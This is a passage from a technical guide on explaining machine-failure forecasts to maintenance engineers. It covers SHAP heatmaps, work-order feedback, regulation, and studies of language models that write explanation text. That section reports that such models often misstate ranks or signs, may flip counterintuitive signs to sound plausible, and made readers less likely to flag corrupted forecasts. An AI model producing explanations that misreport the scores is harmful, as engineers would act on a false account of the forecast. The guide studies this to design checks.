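The software's labels suggest that positive scores raise the predicted risk. If so, these three changes together pushed the risk up, but it fell overall, so smaller changes among the model's 318 inputs must have outweighed them. A list like this should end with a line for all other inputs combined, so that an engineer can see whether the top few account for the change. This recommendation is based on reasoning.

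The software also compares forecasts for different horizons, each made by a separate boosted-tree model. For one turbine on one day, the forecast probability of failure was 12 per cent at five days ahead, 44 per cent at ten and 16 per cent at fifteen. A worn brake pad does not recover between day 10 and day 15, so the peak probably reflects differences between the models, but a planner could easily mistake it for a week of higher risk. Wang had not yet evaluated the software thoroughly with users.

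### Comparing an explanation with earlier ones

An engineer can also check whether the current explanation resembles those of earlier alerts. *Contextual Explanations for Decision Support in Predictive Maintenance* (Kozielski, 2023) tried this on a coal crusher at a power plant. Two sensors on opposite sides of the crusher's shaft recorded vibration and temperature. An outlier detector raised the alarms, rather than a network that forecasts failures, and SHAP scored how much each reading contributed to an alarm.

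Kozielski added two kinds of context to each explanation. The local context is a heatmap of the scores for the current alarm and the five before it. The global context is a graph of one reading's score across all earlier alarms, with a smoothed average.

The crusher failed twice during the recording. Before the first failure, the scores for vibration at one sensor shifted and alarms became more frequent. The vibration itself had fallen more than two months before that failure. A crew told only that vibration was important would probably have looked for a high reading, which is another reason to show the raw trend.

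The local context was less useful than Kozielski suggests. Consistent scores across neighbouring alarms are supposed to support the current alarm, but the scores were also consistent for an alarm raised while the crusher was working normally. The global context changed before both failures, but the raw sensor trends showed the same changes. The number of alarms did not help before the second failure, because the detector fitted the new data badly and alarms had been frequent from the start.

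Kozielski then gave the detector 90 derived quantities, such as slopes and variances, instead of six average readings. The charts became much harder to interpret, even after the scores for each original reading were added together. Kozielski proposes showing the simpler detector's explanation whenever that detector raises a similar alarm. Before the first failure, the simpler detector did so for almost 73 per cent of the alarms. The engineer would get a clearer chart, but it would explain a different model from the one that sent the alert.

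These charts have been tried on only one machine with two failures, and not tested on users, so the case for them rests at best on reasoning. Adding one line to the pump alert, such as "sensor 3 also ranked first in the last five alerts", would give the engineer most of the local context with little extra effort.

### What to file beside the heatmap

The October 2026 study of heatmaps on C-MAPSS, *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ends with a proposal for any similar report that an engineer will read next to a work order. Nguyen and colleagues would file three things, in this order:

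1. The network's accuracy on the published test engines, both as a typical error and as the 2008 competition's penalty score.
2. A deletion curve for the chosen attribution method.
3. The agreement between heatmaps from networks trained with different random seeds, measured on a few engines kept out of training.

If removing the top 20 per cent of readings barely moves the forecast, they call the heatmap "a poster, not a diagnosis".

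Their own results show why both accuracy figures are useful. On FD001, the LSTM and the transformer had similar typical errors, but the LSTM's total penalty was 436 and the transformer's was 807, so the transformer probably made a few forecasts that were far too long. An operator who compared only typical errors would miss this.

The reliability engineer should read all three items before the network goes into service and again after each retraining. They are of little use to a technician because they describe the network's average behaviour on test machines, so they would be identical on every alert until the next retraining. The EXPLAIN Project found that operators, unlike developers, often don't distinguish the forecasting model from the explanation method, so a good accuracy figure next to a heatmap could mislead them into thinking the heatmap is reliable too.

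The proposal needs some changes for the pump. The figures should come from the operator's own pumps, because an engineer can learn almost nothing about them from accuracy on simulated engines. The deletion curve should be compared with a second curve for readings removed in random order. The operator should also decide in advance what to do when a result is poor. For example, if networks trained from two seeds rank different sensors first, the alert could list only the sensors that both rank in their top three. Even with a good deletion curve, a heatmap is not a diagnosis, though the "poster" remark may suggest that it is. The proposal is based on reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues did not try it with engineers.

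### Feedback from completed work orders

The hit rate and the similar cases in the pump alert are only as reliable as the records crews keep. A work order that ends with "bearing replaced" doesn't show whether the bearing was worn. Suppose crews inspected the bearing after 40 alerts and replaced it without examining it after another 15. Counting those 15 as correct would raise the hit rate from 14 in 40 (35 per cent) to 29 in 55 (53 per cent). The form should have fields for what the crew found, which component it was in and the result of the refuting check, with "not inspected" as a possible answer.

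The guidebook recommends building feedback into the normal workflow, keeping the effort small and showing people what their feedback changed. It also warns that operators label similar situations differently depending on their experience, so a company may want an expert to review the labels. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so a technician who corrects an alert on Monday may see the same mistake on Tuesday. This advice is standard, but it comes from people who have tried to run such systems.

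Even careful records are one-sided because crews mostly inspect machines that the network has flagged, so they will find many false alerts but few missed faults. Inspecting a few unflagged pumps at random during planned stops would help correct this. Measuring wear on replaced bearings would also show how close the bearings were to failing. Both suggestions are based on reasoning rather than a cited study.

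Work orders are more useful as a record of outcomes than as an input to the network. Wang's data included 5,735 work orders, which experts excluded from the inputs because they considered them irrelevant to the prediction. Excluding them also prevents the network from learning what technicians already suspected.

### Text written by language models

Software can pass attribution scores to a language model and show the reader the paragraph it writes. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) presents a Python library that does this with ChatGPT. Developers can supply background on the task and specify the reader's level of expertise and language. A technician could then read the pump alert in Polish without knowing what a SHAP value is. The EXPLAIN project added written summaries to its power-plant dashboard and expects them to be useful, but warns about invented content and overreliance.

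The text in an alert has to match the scores, but often it doesn't. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) checked 100 texts describing the four most important SHAP scores behind predictions on subjects such as exam results and credit. About 30 texts got at least one rank, sign or value wrong, although the study deliberately started with the worst of four runs. Around 4 per cent of the signs were wrong. In a pump alert, a wrong sign could present high vibration as a reason to expect the pump to last longer.

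He and Martens then automated the checking. A language model extracts every rank, sign and value from the text, ordinary code compares them with the SHAP scores, and the writing model corrects the mistakes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3. Adding another model to improve the flow of the writing lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the sign of a counterintuitive score. Suppressor variables, such as the warm room that correctly scored +50 cycles in the bearing example, are likely to produce such scores. Reversing the sign would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

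*NEURON* (2026), a clinical study, reports better results. Its written explanations covered inputs that accounted for 94 per cent of the total SHAP score, and they scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for raw SHAP output. Coverage is an easier test than the one He and Martens used, because a text can mention an important input and still give it the wrong sign.

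Text that matches the scores may still not help the reader. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers to test written explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The explanations did not significantly improve the language models' accuracy on tasks such as judging the size of a forecast's error. In one experiment, the language models' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with one for a different week.

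In the most worrying test, the researchers corrupted the input data so that the forecasts were unreliable. The readers, which were two older models rather than people, flagged 30 per cent of these forecasts without the written explanations but only 15 per cent with them. The explanations described the scores for the corrupted data as if they made sense. Engineers might be misled in the same way, but the test did not measure this. Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the explanation.

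In the pump alert, any warning about unfamiliar readings should go at the top. Ordinary code should fill in the numbers, signs and sensor names, since a template copies scores exactly. A language model can then translate the alert or adapt its wording, and its output should go through an automatic check like the one He and Martens used. They tested the check on the accuracy of the text, but the rest of this design is based on reasoning.

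### What EU and aviation texts require

The EU's AI Act is in force, and its obligations are taking effect in stages. According to the EXPLAIN Project's summary, Articles 13 and 14 require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret and use their output properly, and to allow effective human oversight. A tool that only helps to schedule work on an ordinary pump may not count as high-risk. In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, has responded to the Act with proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. It issued them for consultation in November 2025 as a proposed amendment, so they are not yet binding. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations for particular aviation domains. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization,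 EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people need a workable role, with training, clear responsibility and the ability to override the system. A SHAP chart attached to every alert would not meet these aims unless the engineer could interpret it and had the authority to reject the forecast.
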